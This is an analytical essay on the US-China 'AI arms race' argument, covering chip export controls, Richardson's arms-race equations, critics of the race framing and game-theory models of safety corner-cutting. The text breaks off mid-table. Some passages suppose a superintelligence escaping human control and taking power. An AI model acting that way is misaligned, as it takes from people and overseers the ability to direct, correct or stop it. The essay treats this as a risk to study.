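# The AI arms race argument, and who would hold the most power

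## What is being compared with an arms race

People who make the AI arms race argument say that the states and companies building the most capable artificial intelligence are competing much as the great powers once competed to build battleships and nuclear missiles. No side feels safe slowing down, because another might get ahead. Most people who make the argument have the United States and China in mind. Some of them want their own country to develop AI faster, while others think the race could harm everyone, including the winner.

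### The technology and the competitors

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a developer is a company or other body that trains them. To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers become useful. This takes compute, the computing power of specialised chips, which developers install by the thousand in data centres. Governments care about compute partly because they can stop chips, unlike ideas, at the border. A large share of the most advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and the United States restricts which of them China may buy.

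Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all such tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the gap between superintelligence and humans might be like the one between people and frogs. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. Rendall and colleagues think this may have begun in a small way, since AI agents already do a crucial part of the programming. Sceptics answer that even a brilliant idea has to get through procurement and production before it changes much.

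Nobody knows when any of this will arrive. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Predicted dates have since become much earlier, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts thought superintelligence might come as soon as the following year.

Three American developers lead the field: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In mid-November, Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter *AI #195* (2026) listed their newest models as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon. Astra equalled Fable on one index of general capability. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are behind them. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, a start-up whose R1 model startled policymakers in Washington in January 2025, and Moonshot AI, which released Kimi K3 in July 2026. R1 is an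 open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

The US and Chinese governments also take part, but mostly indirectly. The US government controls chip exports and buys AI for its armed forces, and the Chinese government supports its own industry. People disagree about how far ahead the US is, and in what.

### What makes a race an arms race

An arms race is a contest in which rival states build up military power in response to one another, with no fixed finish line. The naval race between Britain and Germany is an example. Germany began building a battle fleet in 1898, which Britain could not ignore because it was an island that depended on imported food. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much better than any other battleship that it made even Britain's own older fleet look obsolete. This let Germany start again from a nearly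 equal position. In 1909, after a public panic about the pace of German building, the British government ordered eight new battleships instead of the four it had planned. The two countries went to war in 1914. Another naval competition followed among the victors, until the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 halted it for a time.

Runners in a sporting race share a course and a finish line, and a fast runner harms the others only by beating them to a medal. The naval race between Britain and Germany had no finish line, and each country cared about its strength relative to the other. Each new ship therefore became a reason to build another, and both countries might have been better off with fewer. Scholars still disagree about whether arms races make war more likely.

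American officials have described AI both as an open-ended race and as a race with a finish line, apparently without noticing the difference. In a January 2026 memorandum on military AI, the Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, expected "a race for the foreseeable future", which is open-ended. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 opens with a comparison to the space race, in the passage that Asia Times quoted, and the space race had a finish line on the Moon. In an open-ended race, a state that falls behind can catch up, as Germany did after 1906. If there is a finish line, and crossing it brings power over everybody else, the loser has no later chance to catch up, and the period just before the finish is the most dangerous.

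### Three contests under one name

"AI arms race" runs together at least three competitions.

The contest to equip armed forces is closest to the traditional meaning of an arms race. The Department of War's memorandum uses the phrase "the AI arms race" while discussing how easily the military can replace software components. It sets up seven projects, including one for fighting with and against AI-enabled weapons and another for turning intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The Secretary of War also wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A state wins this contest by having better forces than its rival, and it has to stay ahead year after year.

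The race to reach AGI or superintelligence first is a contest for a single capability. Those who take it seriously believe that the first to have this capability might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. This is the contest with a finish line, but it is also the one with the least settled goal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) described AGI as matching or beating humans in every cognitive domain, and added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is closer to what most authors call superintelligence, so a country could reach AGI in the ordinary sense without reaching what the report described.

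Developers also compete for subscribers and corporate contracts, and chip makers compete for buyers, which looks like ordinary business. The White House treated this competition as part of the national race too, arguing that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits.

The three races support one another. Revenue from customers, and the hope of more, pays for data centres. Developers use these to train models that the armed forces buy, and one of those models might turn out to be AGI. But the races can also conflict. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to China on certain conditions. Such sales help an American company win customers, but they also give Chinese developers more compute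 for reaching AGI. A government concerned only with winning the AGI race would be unlikely to allow them.

Evidence about one contest is therefore weaker evidence about the others than people tend to assume. For example, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and internet users in the United States and China talked about the Nvidia chips behind DeepSeek's R1 model. American officials saw a leak in their export controls, while Chinese state media saw a failed blockade. Users of the American forum Reddit discussed Nvidia's share price, as the company lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese equivalent, noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. R1 was good evidence that a start-up could build a competitive product cheaply, but much weaker evidence about the Chinese military or about who would reach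 AGI first.

### Two meanings of control

"Controlling AI" has two meanings, and the difference matters more than any other in this subject.

In one sense, humans control an AI system when it does what they intend and they can correct it or switch it off. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, aims at this kind of control. Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop the system.

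The other meaning concerns whose orders the system obeys, which successful alignment does not settle. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would serve an elected government, a company's board or a dictator equally well, and the better it obeyed, the more its owner's character would matter.

The Department of War's memorandum raises both questions. The Secretary tells the department that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". If "alignment" has its technical sense there (the Secretary did not define it), he is choosing to tolerate some disobedience from AI systems for the sake of speed. He also requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use", so that a developer cannot forbid a military application that the law allows. This requirement concerns who gives the orders, and it takes power from an American company rather than the Chinese government.

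Some strategists want to secure both. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarised a paper by RAND, an American policy research institute, which proposes that the United States should "secure U.S. geopolitical advantage and ensure humanity's survival with agency". The first goal concerns which people are in control, and the second whether people are in control at all. These goals can conflict, because a state that slows down to make its AI systems obedient may give up some of its advantage.

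President Trump's slogan "Whoever wins AI wins" is true only if the winner can control what it has built, a condition political slogans usually leave out. In international relations terms, Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy and put itself at the top. If the superintelligence escaped human control, it might take that place instead.

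### How the comparison spread

Researchers first made the comparison as a warning. In 2014 the AI specialist Steve Omohundro said that an arms race in autonomous weapons was already under way, and the following year thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against starting one. In *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a different contest, in which one project might get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. He feared that teams racing for that lead would neglect safety, and later modelled this risk mathematically with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman.

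Bostrom described the race as a hazard in 2014, but some politicians and advisers have since treated it as something to win. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would become ruler of the world. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, urged the United States to compete fiercely, partly because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on safety. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published a report whose first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and a top priority rating from the Secretary of Defense for the supplies the project needed. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

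DeepSeek's release two months later gave the idea a popular image. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. By January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, was saying that "our adversaries are running a wartime arms race", according to Asianet Newsable.

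On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Trump replied the next day that America was ahead of China and should stay there, and that winning would help with the dangers (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). But within two weeks he hosted Xi Jinping in Washington, where the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

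When the presidents met again in Shenzhen that month, Xi called for safety coordination and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary said they did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement applies to the contest between armed forces, but it doesn't limit the race to superintelligence or specify which humans decide.

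Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and Liu and Widder think that talk of a race helps to produce one.

### The argument as a chain

People seldom state the whole argument in one place. Put together, it has six links:

1. When one side makes progress, its rivals have reason to go faster.
2. Going faster leaves less time and money for making AI safe.
3. Whoever gets far enough ahead can turn the lead into lasting dominance.
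4. Rivals who see this coming may attack before the leader gets there.
5. The rivals cannot easily agree on limits, because each fears that the other would cheat.
6. Somebody therefore ends up with far more power than anyone holds today.

These claims can fail separately. The second does not depend on the third, since two companies competing for customers might cut corners on safety even if no lead lasts. The fourth does depend on the third, because a state has little reason to risk war over an advantage that will fade in a year. The fifth matters because, if rivals can make and check a bargain, the earlier claims may be true and still not lead to the last.

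The "somebody" in the sixth claim might be a country, the government or the companies within it, or a few people who can give the most powerful systems orders without anyone else's consent. Power goes to none of them if the systems do not obey.

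## How one side's progress provokes the other's

The first claim in the chain describes a loop. One side builds, the other feels less safe and builds too, and the first then has a new reason to keep building. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began putting this loop into equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War.

### Richardson's equations

Suppose one country has a quantity x of arms and its rival has a quantity y. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives Richardson's two equations for how these quantities change over time:

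dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is how fast a country adds to its arms. The first country builds faster when its rival has more arms (ky) and more slowly when its own arms are already a heavy burden (−ax), an effect Richardson called fatigue. The constant g stands for grievance, meaning whatever would make the country arm even against a rival with no weapons. The rival's equation works the same way, with its own coefficients l, b and h.

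The long-run outcome depends on whether ab, the product of the two countries' fatigue coefficients, is larger than kl, the product of their reaction coefficients. If ab is larger, both countries settle at a steady level of arms. If kl is larger, each round of building provokes a bigger one and the race keeps escalating.

If two identical countries each have a fatigue coefficient of 0.6 a year and a grievance of 1, and each reacts to the other with a strength of 0.5, the race settles at 10 units of arms each. It settles because the product of their reaction strengths (0.25) is less than the product of their fatigue coefficients (0.36). If the reaction strengths rise to 0.8, their product is 0.64, and the race no longer settles. Starting from 10 units, each country would have about 106 after ten years.

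Because only the product of the two reactions matters, a country that reacts weakly can restrain one that reacts strongly. Reactions of 0.9 and 0.3 multiply to 0.27, which is below the 0.36 limit. If the weaker reaction rises to 0.5, the product is 0.45 and the race runs away, even though the other country's reaction has not changed.

The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* explain that even two contented countries (with negative values of g and h) can race if they react strongly enough to each other's arms and already have enough weapons to alarm each other. Richardson thought that people often mistake defensiveness for aggression. He also tried a version of the model in which each country reacts only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, and found that this race always settles. Since real arms races happen, he concluded that this kind of rivalry could not fully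 explain them.

Richardson tested his model on the years before 1914, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined defence budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the larger the total became, the faster it grew, almost exactly as his equations predict for a runaway race. But he had only four data points, and he said himself that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Smith points out that budgets can also grow like this because of pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, or because both countries are arming against a third. Later researchers found little evidence of stable reactions between countries' military budgets. India and Pakistan looked like a good example from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went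 nuclear.

So the model can't forecast an AI race, but we can use it to decide what to look for: how strongly each side reacts to the other, what slows it down, and how much it would build regardless of its rival. AI may differ from battleships most in what slows each side down. A battleship earned no money, so each new one made the next harder to afford. An AI model can earn money to help pay for its successor and can help design it, which weakens the fatigue term. Shortages of chips and electricity could still slow a side down, as could investors losing patience.

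### The security dilemma

Richardson's equations don't explain why a country would react strongly to a rival that only wants to be safe. One explanation is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. This can happen even if neither wants a fight, as long as each is unsure what the other will do with its new strength.

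AI readily creates this uncertainty. A data centre that trains models to defend American computer networks could also train models to attack Chinese ones, and the Chinese government can't tell from a satellite photograph which kind is being trained. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A cautious government will probably assume that its rival is further ahead than it looks. That guess is more frightening because the first state to reach superintelligence might be able to dominate the world.

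However, the dilemma is a full explanation only if both sides mainly want security. If one side is determined to dominate, it will see the other's restraint as an opportunity rather than a reassurance. This is why so much of the argument depends on what China's leaders want.

### Moves and countermoves over chips

The dispute over chips is the best test of the loop so far, and it started before the United States restricted AI chips. In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030, with an industry worth $150 billion. According to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the planners already blamed China's lag on a lack of high-end chips, and the industry ministry made AI chips a priority. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that Xi Jinping told officials in October 2018 to seize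 the high ground in core AI technologies.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fear of losing to China back to the 2017 plan. In 2021 an official commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended increasing the Pentagon's AI spending fivefold and tightening controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. A year later it closed loopholes in those rules, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes, and began requiring licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

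American policy then went back and forth. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a wider rule on the global spread of AI chips, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. The Trump administration also began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, which cost the company billions of dollars in unsold stock. Then it let the sales resume. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that this was badly received by national security experts, who had just been given the *Winning the Race* plan.

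In January 2026 the administration went further and eased its policy on selling China the more powerful H200. Officials had until then refused licences by default, but the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, among them that American customers have enough chips, that a third party tests the chips in the United States, and that sellers check who will use them, including remotely.

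The next gap was remote use, because a Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. On 31 May the bureau reminded exporters that the licence rule for Chinese subsidiaries abroad was still in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. On 16 November it issued an emergency rule on overseas data centres. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule restricts sales to data centres in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary saw a high risk of chips being diverted. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get licences.

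The rule refers to "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors", but in official documents since September "super intelligence" may mean nothing more than AI. That month Trump and Xi agreed to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House, as CBS News reported. The rule's wording is therefore not proof that Washington is racing to superintelligence.

Beijing replied within a day. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where they held hands and hugged briefly but left the chip dispute unresolved (Ng,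 *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

China's more important response has been industrial. Chinese AI chips used to come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, but Chinese firms now design and make them at home, as Chris McGuire explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Their quality is disputed. An Australian university, UTS (2025), rated Huawei's Ascend 910C as comparable to the best American chips, whereas the ChinaTalk interview is subtitled "Why Huawei Can't Catch Nvidia". *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised Chinese developers' costs, and that the developers also adapted by making more efficient models and software that needed less compute. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was never money but the bans on advanced chips,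 according to a second-hand report in IT Brief New Zealand.

These events fit the loop better when controls tightened than when they loosened. When the United States tightened its controls, China put more effort into its own chips, and when Chinese companies found ways around them, American officials wrote new rules. But loosening did not have the opposite effect. After Washington let H20 sales resume in 2025, the Chinese government summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips. UTS expected Beijing to ban them from government purchases and to push harder for self-sufficiency. Perhaps Chinese officials had learned from the controls that the United States could cut them off, and resuming some sales could not undo that lesson. Richardson's equations have no term for this, since the countries in them respond only to what the rival has now.

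Chinese planners already wanted better chips in 2017, five years before the main American export controls, so part of China's effort isn't a reaction to them. Still, Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tougher American measures could lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

### What China's leaders seem to want

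There is little public evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, which is a different goal from independence in chips.

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It mainly aims to get AI into factories, services and other industries, to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 refers to AGI in one cautious phrase, a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies for which wide use matters more to a country than being first to invent them. The government also has not gathered the country's compute in one place, as it would probably have to for a serious national attempt at AGI.

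Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all talked about pursuing AGI. But they have much less to spend. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion at a time when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

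There is also some evidence that China's government sees AI as a strategic contest. Its 2017 plan referred to seizing "the strategic initiative" in international competition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a promise by the state-owned Bank of China to invest 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion), and a Reuters report that the authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. That instruction suggests the government does not see AI as just a general-purpose technology like electricity.

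Rendall and colleagues say that China is not obviously racing, "at any rate in public", and that neither country's AI work yet has the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. A secret Chinese programme is possible, but a large one would need many scarce chips, and Chinese companies already complain that they don't have enough. Most likely, China's leaders want to lead the AI industry and stop depending on American chips, but have not committed themselves to superintelligence. They could change their minds. A Chinese company might also build superintelligence without the government having planned it.

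### Is it an arms race?

Several critics think the comparison itself is wrong, although they do not agree on what is wrong with it.

Paul Scharre, an expert on military technology, argued early on in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI, including what armed forces spend on it, does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the internal combustion engine than a missile.

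He still has a point about military budgets. The Pentagon's request for AI grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. That is about 31% a year, much faster than the roughly 10% a year by which European military budgets grew from 1909 to 1913. But the AI request was only about 0.2% of the Pentagon's total request for 2024.

Private companies spend far more on AI than the Pentagon does. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to company figures that Fortune reported that October, and a large part of it was for AI data centres. The total is about 400 times the Pentagon's AI request for 2024. The navy's budget paid for HMS *Dreadnought*, but companies fund the models that the American armed forces now want within a month of release. Military spending figures therefore leave out most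 of what the military could use. But the companies are spending mainly to beat one another, and would probably spend a lot of this money even if China did not exist. In Richardson's terms, the strongest reactions may be between firms a few miles apart in California.

Scharre's own history also shows that a technology can matter without being a weapon. Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's rose by 7%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. Scharre accepts that countries may be in such a technology race, and he warns that the military competition is dangerous whatever we call it.

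James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, is blunter: "AI is not an arm". He sees mainly a business competition, best measured by revenue and market share. Battleships were easy to count, he argues, but there are so many statistics about AI that people can pick whichever suits their story. For example, Lewis says American private investment is almost three times China's, while Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States. They may have been counting different things.

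Lewis's case is weaker on how governments behave. American officials have now tied their chip rules to a list of arms embargoes, so they treat AI chips at least somewhat like arms. A security dilemma needs only that kind of fear, whether or not the feared object is technically a weapon. He also argues that neither side can deny AI to the other, because a rival can make up for weaker chips with more chips or better software. DeepSeek's success shows that this is partly true, but its chief executive's complaint suggests that the substitutes are expensive. Lewis's remark that neither side will enter security negotiations is out of date, since the two governments are now talking about AI safety.

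In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object to the word "race" because AI competition has no finish line. The naval race before 1914 had no finish line either, so this objection makes AI look more like an arms race. The objection works better against politicians who compare AI to the Moon landing. It would fail if superintelligence turned out to be a finish line, which Arbel and Tokson doubt.

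Their other objection is that knowledge about AI leaks, so a leader who goes faster may speed up its rivals too. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its models to reason at length before answering. The company said little about how o1 worked, but competitors now knew that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, and trained their own models on the answers.

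Richardson's rivals build because they are alarmed, but a developer may also speed up because its competitor has just shown it what to do. This gives a country a reason to hesitate before racing, since part of what it pays for will help its rival. The argument is weaker for hardware. Arbel and Tokson concede that the lead in the machines that print the most advanced chips has lasted for decades, because it depends on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy.

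### Who tells the story

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, as saying that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper he wrote with three co-authors, examines the part technology companies played in this. One of the co-authors based the Transformer article on the paper.

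The article gives several examples. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he warned that restricting facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. In 2024, when California considered requiring developers to test powerful models for safety, a website that received money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on its AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one about copyright.

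Palantir and Scale AI both called for more military spending on AI to counter China. Both stood to gain directly from that spending, and both won large defence contracts. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that people with industry interests have used the idea of an arms race since the mid-2010s, mainly to resist regulation.

A self-interested person can still be right, though. Arms manufacturers profited from the naval race before 1914, but the German fleet was real. The AI race is not entirely the industry's invention either, since China's 2017 plan and Xi's instructions to his officials were public. The companies also disagree about what the race requires. Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants tighter controls so that China does not build powerful AI first. The same slogan can be used to argue for or against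 selling chips to China, so it provides little information about China itself.

Lobbying only partly explains Washington's beliefs. Some of the officials and researchers behind the 2022 controls seem to have been sincerely worried about AGI. Transformer points out that they had patrons too. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded two of the research institutes that shaped Biden's policy. Under its new name, it is also Transformer's main funder. So Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about who tells the story looks well supported, at least for the version about superintelligence. He can still accept that there is competition and that China wants to lead in AI, while denying that China is running the race Americans describe.

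### Does calling it a race make it one?

Arbel and Tokson think the AI race is a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because of the actions it inspires. Rendall and colleagues also worry that China might feel compelled to race because Americans insist that it already is. For this to happen, the belief has to change what Americans do, the Chinese have to notice, and China's leaders then have to adopt the goal that Americans attributed to them.

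There is good evidence that the belief changes American policy. Officials around President Biden told the news site Axios that they had calculated every move to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". Vice President Vance has suggested that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Pete Hegseth has said that in military AI "speed wins". At a hearing in May 2025, Republican Senator Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

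Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one person's remark, but it shows how the phrase could do harm by weakening the people on the other side who want restraint.

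So far, however, there is little sign that China's leaders have adopted superintelligence as a goal in response. They have built up their own chip industry, but the export controls explain that better than the rhetoric does. The Chinese ministries' objection in November 2026 was to a rule about data centres. If American officials never said "race" again but kept the controls, Beijing would have almost as much reason to want its own chips. Talk of a race matters mostly because it makes such policies easier to pass.

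Seen this way, the claim is about half right. American policy, and the beliefs behind it, have helped to create a contest over chips, but they have not yet produced a Chinese rush to superintelligence. Richardson's example of the calm and the excitable country shows how that could change. As long as China reacts weakly, American alarm may not be enough to cause a runaway race, but a moderately stronger Chinese reaction could start one. China might react more strongly whatever Americans call the competition, because its leaders would have reason to be alarmed if they saw an American company getting close to superintelligence.

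## Why racing can make AI less safe

A developer that spends six months testing a model could have spent them building the next one. If a rival is close behind, the developer may lose its lead in that time. So the second claim in the argument is that racing developers and states will skimp on safety, even if they understand the danger and would all prefer to be careful.

### A model of corner-cutting

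*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of the claim. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster. A winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

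A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and that the stronger one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the weaker team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its chance of success would then be about s − Δ, so that is also what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e), the leader's chance of success multiplied by what a rival's success is worth. Overtaking does not pay as long as

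s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity is only 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The teams' skills are the same in both cases, but the weaker team is less desperate in the second. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

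Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the enmity is 1, two teams that know everything about each other run an average risk of 67%. If neither knows anybody's capability, including its own, the risk is 50%. A team without this knowledge can't tell whether a small cut in safety would turn a loss into a win. It usually wouldn't, and the team would carry the extra risk every time it won. A team that knows it is just behind can work out how much to cut, and a leader that knows its lead is thin has to cut first.

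At an enmity of 0.5, teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' run no risk, while teams that know both run a 42% risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 56%. Today's developers are probably closest to knowing both, since they publish test scores for each new model.

Extra competitors usually increase the risk too. When teams are fully informed and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83%.

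These percentages shouldn't be taken literally, because nobody can measure a developer's lead in units of safety. They also depend on harsh assumptions. At an enmity of 1, the model treats losing the race as equal to disaster, so a losing team will accept any risk, but most people would think human extinction worse than losing to a rival. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although some safety work makes a product better, since customers want an AI system that does what they ask. It is easier to believe the general pattern, that teams should take fewer precautions when the race is closer or the rivalry more bitter.

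### Which game are states playing?

A government may face the simpler choice of whether to race at all. People who think it has to race often call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. Others call it a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other won't. If a government were certain that its rival had stopped, it would have a reason to speed up in a prisoner's dilemma, but a reason to stop in a trust dilemma.

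In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a model for RAND that can produce either game. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one, with less effort put into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control.

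A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff, but accelerating also reduces that payoff by c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma; if it is smaller, the game is a trust dilemma, which the paper calls a coordination game.

For example, let coming first be worth 10 and coming second 2, and let a country that stays slow against a fast rival have a 25% chance of winning. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. A country's expected payoffs look like this at a cost below 2 and at a cost above it:

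| What the countries do | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates and its rival holds back | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It holds back and its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

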